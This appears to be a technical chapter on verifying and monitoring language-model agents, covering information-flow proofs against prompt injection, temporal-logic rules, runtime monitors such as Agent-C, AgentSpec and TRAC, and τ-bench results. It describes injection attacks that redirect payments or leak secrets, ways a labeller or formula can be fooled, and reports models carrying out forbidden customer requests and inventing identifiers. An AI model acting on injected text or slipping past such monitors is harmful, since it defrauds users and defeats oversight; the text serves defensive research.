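In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. Randori's program had endorsed the contents, which it had to do to make any payment. No secret leaked, so the theorem still held. Without endorsement, the attacks failed, but so did honest versions of the task. A label records that the text came from an untrusted file, but not whether the bill is real. The model itself decides what to endorse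 when it writes the program, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from endorsing too much.

### Judging an agent against one that never obeys

Dongol's PlanTERS framework covers agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted text. A trusted program carries out the plan, and a runtime monitor checks every call and read. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, which tool calls it makes in response, and when. An injected call may contain any secret in the agent's memory. A proof that covers all these choices therefore covers models much easier to manipulate than any real one.

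Dongol compares this agent with a *reference agent* that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference. More precisely, let Sec, Act and Obs be the secrets, the attacker's inputs and the attacker's observations in a run. Whenever two runs τ₁ and τ₂ of the agent satisfy

$$\text{Act}(\tau_1) = \text{Act}(\tau_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Obs}(\tau_1) \ne \text{Obs}(\tau_2)$$

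there must be two runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ of the reference, with the same starting memory and secrets as τ₁ and τ₂, such that

$$\text{Act}(\rho_1) = \text{Act}(\rho_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Obs}(\rho_1) \ne \text{Obs}(\rho_2)$$

The reference runs may use a different attacker input from the agent's runs. Suppose an email that isn't a meeting request tricks the calendar assistant into sending the calendar. The attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine meeting request, so relative security still holds. If an injection instead makes the assistant send a password reset code, relative security fails, because no email makes the reference reveal the code.

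Another of Dongol's agents looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. The plan sends nothing to the outside world. An injected instruction makes the agent fetch a web address that contains the account number, so two runs with different account numbers fetch different addresses. The reference fetches nothing, so this difference violates relative security.

### The fence theorem

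The summariser becomes secure if the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a *fence*. The fence theorem generalises the example to every plan. It requires the monitor to withdraw every tool that an injection could call, at the first untrusted read, and never to give any of them back. The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference:

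1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to obey, so both agents do the same thing.
2. From that read on, the monitor silently denies every injected call. The reference waits while this happens.
3. When the agent takes a step of its plan, the reference takes the same step. Both monitors are in the same state, so they make the same decision.
4. The two runs therefore have the same secrets, attacker inputs and visible calls. Any leak of the agent is also a leak of the reference.

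To prevent leaks, the fence must lock the sending tool before the plan reads the email. In one variant, the plan reads an email, then a secret, and then locks the tool, so an injected call can send the secret just before the lock. Locking the tool after the email but before the secret protects the secret, but an injected call can still send whatever was in memory when the run began. A loop that restores the tools must also start a fresh session with the model, or the model may follow instructions in an old email when the tools return.

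A fence can make an agent useless. The refund agent has to answer Ana after reading her message, and a fence on the reply tool would block the answer. Relative security doesn't account for this loss, because the reference runs under the same monitor and can't answer either, so a monitor that denied everything would make any agent relatively secure.

Human approval can replace the fence in such cases. However, if a clerk approves one use of the reply tool, an injected call can use up the approval and send a secret. Approving the exact text prevents this, because only that text can go out. But an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether a secret equals the approved text, because an injected copy would arrive a step early.

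Isabelle checked the fence theorem and the verdicts on 25 small agents. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines, which Dongol produced with help from Claude Code. Each example isolates one mechanism, and some of the secure verdicts cover only the attack in the example.

The definition has a loophole. Suppose the refund agent tells customers whether they have entered the right six-digit code, and an injection makes it print the code. An attacker can tell any two codes apart in the reference by guessing one of them. Printing the code therefore counts as relatively secure, although without the injection an attacker would need about 500,000 guesses on average to find it. Dongol also defines *uniform relative security*, in which a single reference input has to work for all secrets. This stricter definition rules out printing the code, and the fence theorem's proof also establishes it.

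Dongol excludes attacks that make the agent act without leaking anything, probabilistic guarantees, mistakes in the plan, groups of agents, and tools whose answer depends on the request. The framework also excludes models whose obedience depends on a secret, and agents whose model selects each call during the run, as in the original refund agent. To use PlanTERS, the shop would have to fix the order of steps in advance, for example to identify the customer, look up the order, read the message, pay and reply.

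### Hijacking without a leak

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to injected actions. *Relative integrity* means, roughly, that an attacker can't make the agent do anything that the reference wouldn't also do after reading some other untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice also contains an instruction to pay Mallory and the agent follows it, the agent makes two payments. The reference only ever makes one, so relative integrity fails, even though no secret has leaked.

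But an instruction to change the payee to Mallory is compatible with relative integrity, because the invoice could have named Mallory in the first place. The two successful attacks on Randori would satisfy relative integrity for the same reason. In both frameworks, a user who asks an agent to pay whatever a document says lets whoever writes the document control the payment.

An agent can have both relative security and relative integrity and still be unsafe. In Dongol's model of a support desk, a language model checks whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and one injected email can make it accept any customer. The agent still has both properties because, for each order, the reference would send the same details to someone who knew the credential, and it already lets an attacker test guesses. The agent fails *relative robustness*, which requires the same pair of reference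 runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions, because no single email to the reference works for two different credentials. The weakness is realistic, since one input in the records of Tensor Trust, a game in which players protect accounts with prompts, got past 43 defences that used 36 different codes. The fix is to have the model extract the credential from the email and have ordinary code compare it with the stored one.

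### How these proofs relate to pRHL

No one appears to have published a pRHL proof about a language-model agent. LLMbda's theorem comes closest. For programs that always finish, it corresponds to a pRHL judgement that compares an agent with itself and requires equal visible results. For other programs, the theorem is weaker than that judgement, which requires a coupling between the two runs. No coupling exists if one run is more likely to finish than the other. LLMbda's theorem covers all programs, so no one has to construct a proof for each one as in pRHL, but LLMbda's interpreter has to stop some harmless runs.

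PlanTERS has no probabilities. Dongol treats each possible outcome of the model's random choices as a behaviour that the attacker may select. Both runs get the same outcome, much like in the identity coupling. Relative security involves two runs of the agent and two of the reference, so a single pRHL judgement can't express it. But the proof of the fence theorem needs only one run of each, and the reference takes no step during denied calls, just as one program takes no step in pRHL's one-sided rules.

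Neither system removes pRHL's difficulty with prompts that contain the secret. PlanTERS doesn't cover random choices that depend on a secret. In LLMbda, a greeting written from a prompt containing Ben's address carries S, so a tool that checks for S won't send it to Ana, even if the address had no effect on the greeting.

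## How linear temporal logic states rules about sequences of actions

The rule that the shop's agent must identify the owner before any refund constrains the order of events in a single run. Linear temporal logic can express such rules directly, even if the state doesn't record past events.

### The operators

LTL formulas are built from *propositions*, which are true or false at each step of a trace. For order A1, let *identified* be true when the agent confirms who owns the order, *accepted* when it tells Ana that the shop accepts her return, and *refund* when a refund goes through. Formulas combine propositions with "not", "and", "or", "implies" (→) and operators about time:

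| Formula | Name | True at step *i* if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | φ is true at step *i* + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to *j* − 1 |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true at step *i* or some later step |
| □φ | always | φ is true at step *i* and every later step |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true forever |

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) takes "next" and "until" (U) as basic operators. It defines ◇φ ("eventually φ") as true U φ, and □φ ("always φ") as ¬◇¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step.

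Two of the shop's rules are then

$$\neg \text{refund}\; W\; \text{identified} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box(\text{accepted} \rightarrow \Diamond\, \text{refund})$$

The identification rule means that no refund goes through until the agent has identified the owner. It needs the weak until because the ordinary until would also require an identification to happen, so a conversation in which Ana only asks about opening hours would break the rule. The payment rule means that every accepted return is eventually paid, whether in the next step or months later.

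Both formulas allow more than they appear to. The identification rule stops applying after the first identification, so if the propositions covered all orders at once, the agent could identify Ana and then refund Ben's order. Under the payment rule, one refund could satisfy the requirement for two accepted returns, and a refund of one cent would count. LTL has no variables, so the shop needs separate propositions and a separate copy of each rule for every order. It also has to define *refund* as a refund of the correct amount.

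### Traces that end

These definitions assume that a trace goes on forever, but conversations end. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi studied a version for finite traces, LTLf, in which "always" means at every step up to the last and "eventually" means at some step up to the last. At the last step, ○φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. Some formulas also change meaning. In ordinary LTL, □◇φ means that φ is true infinitely often, but in LTLf it means only that φ is true at the last step.

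The shop has to decide where a trace ends before it can judge whether the agent complied with the payment rule. Suppose the agent accepts Ana's return, Ana closes the chat, and an overnight job sends the money. The chat violates the rule if the shop treats it as a complete trace, but if the shop treats it as the beginning of a longer one, the refund can still arrive in time.

### Safety and liveness

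Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give exact definitions of two kinds of rule:

- A rule is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A rule is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

The identification rule is a safety property. Once a refund has gone through without an identification, nothing later can undo the violation. The payment rule is a liveness property, because a trace with an unpaid return can always continue with a refund.

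Some rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. For example, ¬refund U identified, which uses the ordinary until, combines the safety property ¬refund W identified with the liveness property ◇identified. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property in this way.

### From Hoare triples to "always"

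Hoare triples can prove some safety properties without searching through traces. If *I* is an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every action preserves it, then □*I* holds. The harness proof therefore also establishes □(refunded ≤ paid).

Jensen's Isabelle framework for GOAL agents contains a more general theorem. It considers rules of the form "whenever φ is true, it stays true until ψ, if ψ ever happens". An agent obeys such a rule exactly when

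$$\{\varphi \wedge \neg\psi\}\; a\; \{\varphi \vee \psi\}$$

holds for every action *a* the agent can take. If ψ is "false", this is the rule for invariants.

To prove the identification rule, let φ be refunded = 60 and let ψ mean that the agent has identified the owner. The tools `find_user` and `get_order` leave the total at 60. If the harness blocks refunds until the agent has identified the owner, then `refund` also leaves the total at 60 when ψ is false. The triple therefore holds for all three tools, and no refund can precede the identification, however long the conversation is.

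### Model checking

*Model checking* automates the search for a violation. It explores every possible run of a system with finitely many states. To check the payment rule, a model checker works as follows:

1. It negates the formula. The negation of □(accepted → ◇refund) is ◇(accepted ∧ □¬refund), which means that at some point the agent accepts a return and no refund ever follows.
2. It turns the negation into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those that pass through a marked state infinitely often. Here the machine needs two states, "waiting" and "unpaid", and "unpaid" is marked. At any step where *accepted* is true and *refund* is false, the machine may move from "waiting" to "unpaid". It can stay there only as long as no refund occurs.
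3. It runs the system and the automaton side by side, so each combined state consists of one state of each.
4. It searches for a loop that the system can reach and that passes through a marked state. Such a loop is a violating run, for instance one in which the agent accepts the return and then looks up the same order forever. If there is no such loop, every run satisfies the formula.

The difficulty is the number of states. Suppose that for each 100-dollar order the harness records the refund total in whole dollars, whether the agent has identified the owner, and whether it has accepted a return. One order then has 101 × 2 × 2 = 404 possible states, two orders have 163,216, and three have about 66 million.

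### Checking agents that have beliefs and plans

Researchers have used model checking on *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, whose programs store explicit beliefs and goals and choose among plans that a programmer has written. The main tool is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe in *Model checking agent programming languages*. AJPF runs the agent's actual program on a Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try an alternative. It abandons a path when it reaches a state it has already explored. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that AJPF also builds the combined automaton bit by bit during the search.

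AJPF's formulas add operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions to LTL. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a robot searches a collapsed building for a trapped person. With B for "the robot believes", one formula that AJPF verified is

$$\Box(B\,\text{can\_leave} \rightarrow (B\,\text{found} \vee B\,\text{area\_empty}))$$

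The team did not model the rubble or the sensors. Whenever the robot requested sensor data, AJPF tried both a person in view and no person in view. The result therefore covers any sequence of sensor readings but concerns only what the robot believes. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, the team had to assume that the sensors are accurate, the motors work and the person stays still. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

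In the same work, the team checked a program that steers a satellite to its place in a formation. The table shows how the search grew as they allowed more faults. The formulas differ somewhat between rows, which accounts for part of the growth.

| Thrusters that may break | What AJPF proved, if planning works | Combined states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, if its manoeuvres succeed | 33 | 10 seconds |
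| One | The same, if repairs also succeed | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of three | It eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |

The team could not check the one-thruster formula with all three thrusters, because the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. Still, the search found mistakes that simulations and hardware tests had missed. The program did not handle a thruster that broke after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or one that failed again after a repair.

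AJPF is also slow for each state it visits. In the 2011 work, it took 9 hours to explore 23,655 states when checking one property of two rubbish-collecting robots. An earlier version of the same example, translated into the input language of the model checker Spin, had taken 65 seconds for 333,413 states. AJPF executes many low-level Java instructions for each step of the agent, but developers don't have to write a translation for every agent language. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) presents an extension that exports the states to Spin and to Prism, a probabilistic model checker. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) still criticises AJPF for exploring the whole state space again for each property.

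A language-model agent has no written plans, so a model checker would have to try every action at every step. It would then report that the payment rule fails, because in some of those runs the agent never requests the refund, even if a real agent would almost always request it.

### Monitoring by rewriting the formula

To monitor a trace as it happens, Alamdari and colleagues use *formula progression*, which splits a formula into what must be true now and what must be true from the next step on. Write prg(φ) for what remains of φ after the current step. Then

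$$
\begin{aligned}
prg(p) &= \text{true if the proposition } p \text{ is true now, and false otherwise}\\
prg(\bigcirc\varphi) &= \varphi\\
prg(\Box\varphi) &= prg(\varphi) \wedge \Box\varphi\\
prg(\Diamond\varphi) &= prg(\varphi) \vee \Diamond\varphi\\
prg(\varphi\; W\; \psi) &= prg(\psi) \vee (prg(\varphi) \wedge (\varphi\; W\; \psi))
\end{aligned}
$$

For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites each part separately. If the result simplifies to "true", the verdict is *satisfied*, and if it simplifies to "false", the verdict is *violated*. Otherwise the verdict is *undecided*, and the monitor applies the remaining formula to the next step.

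Suppose the shop adds a confirmation rule, ¬refund W confirmed, which forbids a refund until Ana has confirmed the amount. Here is what remains of each rule after each step of a short conversation:

| Step | Event | True now | Identification rule | Confirmation rule | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_user` returns user 7 | none | ¬refund W identified | ¬refund W confirmed | □(accepted → ◇refund) |
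| 2 | `get_order(A1)` returns owner 7 | identified | true | ¬refund W confirmed | □(accepted → ◇refund) |
| 3 | The agent accepts the return | accepted | true | ¬refund W confirmed | ◇refund ∧ □(accepted → ◇refund) |
| 4 | `refund(A1, 40)` | refund | true | false | □(accepted → ◇refund) |

At step 1, the identification rule becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬refund W identified)), which simplifies to the original formula. At step 2, *identified* is true, so the formula becomes true. Step 3 adds the obligation ◇refund to the payment rule, and the refund at step 4 fulfills it. But Ana never confirmed the amount, so at step 4 the confirmation rule becomes false ∨ (false ∧ (¬refund W confirmed)), which is false. At the end, the identification rule is satisfied, the confirmation rule is violated and the payment rule is undecided.

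To prevent the violation, the monitor must rewrite the formulas for step 4 when the model proposes the refund, before the harness executes it. The monitor then blocks the call and keeps the formulas from step 3. This prevents a breach of the confirmation rule but leaves ◇refund unsatisfied, so the agent must still refund Ana.

The monitor can never determine whether the payment rule holds, however long it runs, because after any finite trace the agent could still pay every accepted return, or it could accept another and never pay it.

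Alamdari and colleagues prove that the verdicts are sound if the *labeller*, the component that decides which propositions are true at each step, makes no mistakes. "Violated" then means that no continuation can satisfy the rule. To label `refund`, the labeller may only need to read the tool's name and result. To label *accepted*, it has to interpret the agent's messages, and if it misses "we'll take it back", the monitor never registers the obligation.

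Progression can also detect a problem late. For example, no trace satisfies ◇refund ∧ □¬refund, but these rules alone leave the formula unchanged at every step without a refund, so the monitor keeps reporting "undecided". Monitors that translate the whole formula into an automaton in advance can detect such contradictions. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because developers can add or remove rules without rebuilding an automaton, and because the remaining formula shows exactly what the agent still has to do.

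### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can detect more than it can prevent. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which can only observe a program's steps and stop the program enforces only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

1. The monitor has only the current run to go on, so the policy must judge each run separately. This excludes noninterference, so a monitor can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy that also forbids some harmless runs.
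2. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a bad beginning in the hope that a later step will repair it. Once it rejects a beginning, it must reject every continuation.
3. It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never act.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has received a payment. A monitor can block every action by the seller except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller act. The same problem arises after the shop accepts Ana's return.

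Adding a deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property. For example, the shop could require a refund within three steps of acceptance:

$$\Box(\text{accepted} \rightarrow (\text{refund} \vee \bigcirc(\text{refund} \vee \bigcirc(\text{refund} \vee \bigcirc\,\text{refund}))))$$

Each step without a refund removes one layer. After two such steps, only *refund* remains, so the monitor blocks every other action. If the agent has not identified Ana by then, the deadline forbids `find_user` and the identification rule forbids `refund`, so the agent can do nothing. Even without this conflict, an agent that stops acting never reaches the deadline, and Ana gets no money.

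A deadline of three days would be more useful to Ana, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because time passes anyway. So although Schneider showed that every property such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, some safety properties can't be enforced. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe.

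### Monitors that edit actions

Ligatti and colleagues study more powerful monitors, called *edit automata*, which can suppress an action or insert one of their own. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, and release them once the series is complete. For instance, it could hold back the message that accepts Ana's return until the agent requests the refund, and then release both. If the agent never requests the refund, Ana doesn't get the message, so the shop hasn't made her a promise it fails to keep.

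This method enforces only some liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues prove that it works for every *renewal property* that a program can check on finite traces and that the empty trace satisfies. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The payment rule for one order meets this condition because a valid infinite trace keeps returning to points where the shop owes nothing.

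A monitor that holds back the agent's actions until the shop owes nobody money can fail when there are many customers. Suppose the agent accepts Ana's return, accepts Ben's, pays Ana, accepts Carla's, pays Ben, and continues like this forever. Every customer gets paid, but after the first acceptance the shop always owes somebody money. If the monitor must preserve the original order of actions, it could never safely release them.

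Holding actions back also works only if the agent can continue without their real results. The monitor can delay a message that needs no answer, but not a request for Ana to confirm the amount, because the agent needs her reply to continue. If the monitor inserted the refund itself, it would not have to wait for the model, but it would need access to the payment service and a reliable way to work out how much the shop owes.

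## Enforcing temporal rules on language-model agents

An LTL monitor requires a truth value for each proposition at every step, but a language-model agent produces only text and tool calls. Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, avoids interpreting most of the text because its rules refer to tool calls, their results and the tools' own data.

### Checking a call as the model writes it

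In Agent-C's language, with the refund agent's tool names substituted, the rule that an agent must identify a customer before opening an order is:

```
before(
  get_order(order=o), True,
  f: find_user(email=.*),
  output(f) != "Error: user not found" &&
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f) &&
  state(exists_order(o)) == true
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the call the rule restricts, and `True` means the rule applies to every such call. The next line requires an earlier call to `find_user`, with any email address, and names that call *f*. The last three lines require that *f* found a user, that this user owns the order, and that the order exists. `output` reads a result from the trace. `state` runs a read-only query on the tools' data, so Agent-C can look up an order's owner without showing the order to the model. Because `o` is a variable, one rule covers every order,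 unlike in plain LTL.

Suppose Ana asks about order A1 and the model immediately writes `get_order(A1)`. Agent-C handles the call as follows:

1. It parses the call while the model is writing it, first the tool's name and then each argument. It discards any argument of the wrong type.
2. Once the call is complete, it runs the queries that the rule needs. They show that A1 exists and belongs to user 7.
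3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rule into a logical formula. Z3, an automatic solver, determines whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule. None can, because nothing that happens later can supply the missing earlier call to `find_user`.
4. Agent-C erases the call, and the model generates a new one, with a penalty that discourages it from repeating the violation.
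5. If the model now writes `find_user("ana@example.com")`, the call passes. The harness runs it and adds the result, user 7, to the trace. When the model next writes `get_order(A1)`, that call passes too.

If Z3 can't confirm that a call complies, for example because Z3 times out, Agent-C rejects the call. If the model produces no acceptable call after a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message for its next turn.

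Erasing part of a reply requires access to the model's token probabilities, which closed models don't fully expose. With those models, Agent-C discards the whole reply and sends the prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent obeyed every rule with both methods, but it completed 42.1% of retail tasks with partial erasure and 36.5% with repeated prompts. Repeating prompts also used about 30% more input tokens.

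Agent-C can also express rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it", but it can't force the model to make the later call. If the model stops without making it, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error. The theorem that finished runs comply with the specification doesn't cover such runs.

### Rules with a trigger and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a simpler rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, the shop could require approval for large refunds:

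```
rule @large_refund
trigger refund
check amount_over_50
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Just before the agent calls `refund`, AgentSpec evaluates `amount_over_50`, a small function the developer supplies. If it returns true, AgentSpec asks the user to approve the call. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a substitute action or make the model re-examine its plan. AgentSpec's rule language has no temporal operators, so developers have to code any rule about the order of events in a custom function.

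In tests of agents that write code, AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of unsafe executions. It prevented all hazardous actions in ten categories of tasks for simulated robots and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios tested. The checks took milliseconds. But when Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write the driving rules, AgentSpec prevented violations in only five of eight scenarios, a difference that came from the rules because the enforcement mechanism was the same.

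### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Each domain has a written policy and a database. The benchmark scores task completion mainly by comparing the final database with a reference answer. The team added 17 adversarial tasks per domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's reservation.

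*Conformance* is the share of runs that obey the policy, and *utility* is the share that obey it and also complete the task. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both leading models in 2025. The table gives the percentages for the ordinary tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
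|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

On these tasks, the two unrestricted models both obeyed the policy in about 86% of runs. Their overall scores differ because of the adversarial tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the policy in only 12 of 34 and GPT-5 in about three quarters. Claude carried out the forbidden request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks and 2 of the 17 airline tasks. GPT-5 did so in 3.9% of retail runs and 2.0% of airline runs. Neither model carried out a forbidden request when running with Agent-C.

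A run that completes the task but breaks a rule has zero utility, so Agent-C can raise utility just by making the agent reach the same result in a permitted way. The higher utility therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents finished more tasks.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec only on the open Qwen3 models. They also included DynaGuard, a language model that judges each action against the policy written in plain English. Each cell gives conformance and then utility on the ordinary tasks, in percent.

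| Model and tasks | Unrestricted | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 / 25.5 | 77.1 / 9.6 | 84.1 / 37.4 | 100 / 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5 / 11.3 | 69.2 / 7.2 | 85.8 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 / 17.3 | 69.4 / 17.0 | 79.3 / 38.7 | 100 / 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7 / 12.0 | 65.8 / 16.8 | 65.3 / 26.7 | 100 / 39.3 |

Agent-C does best in almost every comparison, although AgentSpec has higher utility on the airline tasks with the largest model. AgentSpec may do worse elsewhere partly because of the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it. In one adversarial task, a customer identifies herself correctly and then asks to return a laptop from someone else's order. The agent with AgentSpec opened the order because no rule checked who owned it. AgentSpec lets developers write their own conditions, so a function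 that looks up the order's owner might have caught this.

### What the 100% refers to

Kamath and colleagues encoded the benchmark's policies as formulas, and Agent-C blocks any call that would break one. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show that the formulas match the policies, and the same limitation applies to Soteria's zero violations.

Kamath and colleagues explain the exception that lets refunds go to a gift card as covering an existing card in the user's own account, but their formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text `gift_card`. Unless another rule or the tool itself checks who owns the card, an agent could send Ana's refund to a stranger's gift card and still satisfy the formula.

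The policy also requires the customer's explicit approval for some actions, but no tool result records that approval. The team therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the model calls to record that the customer has agreed. This means the guarantee for this rule depends on the judgement of the model it is supposed to restrain. If the model calls the tool when Ana has only asked a question, the solver finds an approval in the trace and allows the refund.

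### When a language model labels the events

TRAC, the monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built on formula progression, assigns such judgements to a separate labeller, which can itself be a language model.

To test this division of labour, the team had agents deliver packages, cook in a text-based game and carry out science tasks, then searched the logs for violations. TRAC with a language model as its labeller found violations more reliably than language models that judged the whole log themselves. Even with a small labeller, it did better than the largest model judging alone. Giving the judges a list of which propositions were true at each step didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events.

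The team then isolated this difficulty with artificial logs, in which each step was a sentence about, for example, a red oval and a deer. Models had to decide whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the two events, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. Frontier models handled this rule well, but their accuracy fell in the same way on a more complex one. Newer models may handle longer gaps, but formula progression avoids the problem because it never has to search the log again.

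The labels are the least reliable part of this method. In the cooking and science tasks, language models labelled propositions with 87% to 99% accuracy, but in the delivery task all six models scored between 77% and 79%. Even a highly accurate labeller can make errors in many conversations. If it is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a conversation that needs 50 labels has a 64% chance of at least one error.

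TRAC's soundness theorem assumes a perfect labeller, so it does not cover labelling mistakes. Suppose a fraudster writes "you checked who I am yesterday", and the labeller marks *identified* as true. Given this false label, the monitor correctly reduces the formula ¬refund W identified to "true" and allows every later refund in the conversation. If the labeller instead marks *refund* as true when no refund happened, the monitor reports a permanent violation.

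A variant of TRAC restarts the formula after each verdict to limit the damage from such errors. But restarting can change what a rule means. In the ordinary refund conversation, the agent identifies the owner at step 2, which satisfies the rule, and pays at step 4. If the formula restarts after step 2 and *identified* is true only at the moment of identification, the monitor reports the legitimate refund as a violation. To prevent this, the shop would have to define *identified* so that it stays true for the rest of the conversation.

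Another variant samples possible continuations of a run to predict violations up to three steps ahead. When the risk is high, it can choose the safest of five sampled actions, remind the model of the remaining obligation, or switch to a model prompted only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these responses reduced violations without a large loss in task performance. None guarantees compliance, because each relies on a model to choose a better action.

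### One set of formulas for scoring, blocking and training

*AgentLTL* uses the same formulas for three purposes. Like Agent-C's rules, they can contain variables and refer to a call's arguments and result. The first use is to grade a finished trace τ. Each formula has a weight, and the compliance score is

$$C(\tau) = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated formulas}}{\text{total weight of all formulas}}$$

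If the shop gives weight 4 to identification, 4 to the refund limit and 2 to confirmation, a conversation that breaks only the confirmation rule scores 0.8. A conversation in which the agent pays a stranger without checking their identity could still score 0.6, so a high average score doesn't show that serious violations are rare.

The second use is to check each call before it runs. During these checks, AgentLTL skips formulas that no finite trace can refute, and evaluates them at the end of the run. The benchmark had twelve kinds of procedure, each requiring 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Seven models each made 360 runs per setting. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the harness blocks a violating call and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model repeats it unchanged. This raised compliance for five of the seven models, mostly the weaker ones, and raised the share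 of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. Two strong models did slightly worse.

Block-and-warn can't guarantee that a forbidden call never runs, so it tests whether models respond to warnings. If the refund agent requested `refund(A1, 100)` twice, the shop would overpay, but models rarely repeated blocked calls. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same formula. It gave the worst results for four of the seven models, because a model can't correct its mistake after the run has ended.

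The third use is training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on 300 simplified examples with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high reward. On procedures held out of training, including some with unfamiliar tool names, answer accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and correct answers and similarity to a reference trace made up the rest, so the gains can't be attributed to the formulas alone. Unlike a check before each call, training only makes violations less likely, so a trained agent still needs a monitor if a rule must never be broken.

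### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, got much less encouraging results on τ-bench. They tested three designs in 2,970 conversations with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and then, with a different prompt, acted as a verifier that could reject the proposed action. Only one of these verifiers had the policy rules in its prompt.

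In the table, the first number is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is the percentage completed without any violation.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier without policy rules | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
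| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in all but one setting the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. The rate was just as low without the verifier, so the verifier didn't cause it. Planning and verification also multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" of the title.

Most of the violations involved identifiers that the model had made up. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to give personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted the search, and τ-bench counted the task as a success. The audit found identifier violations in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations on the retail tasks.

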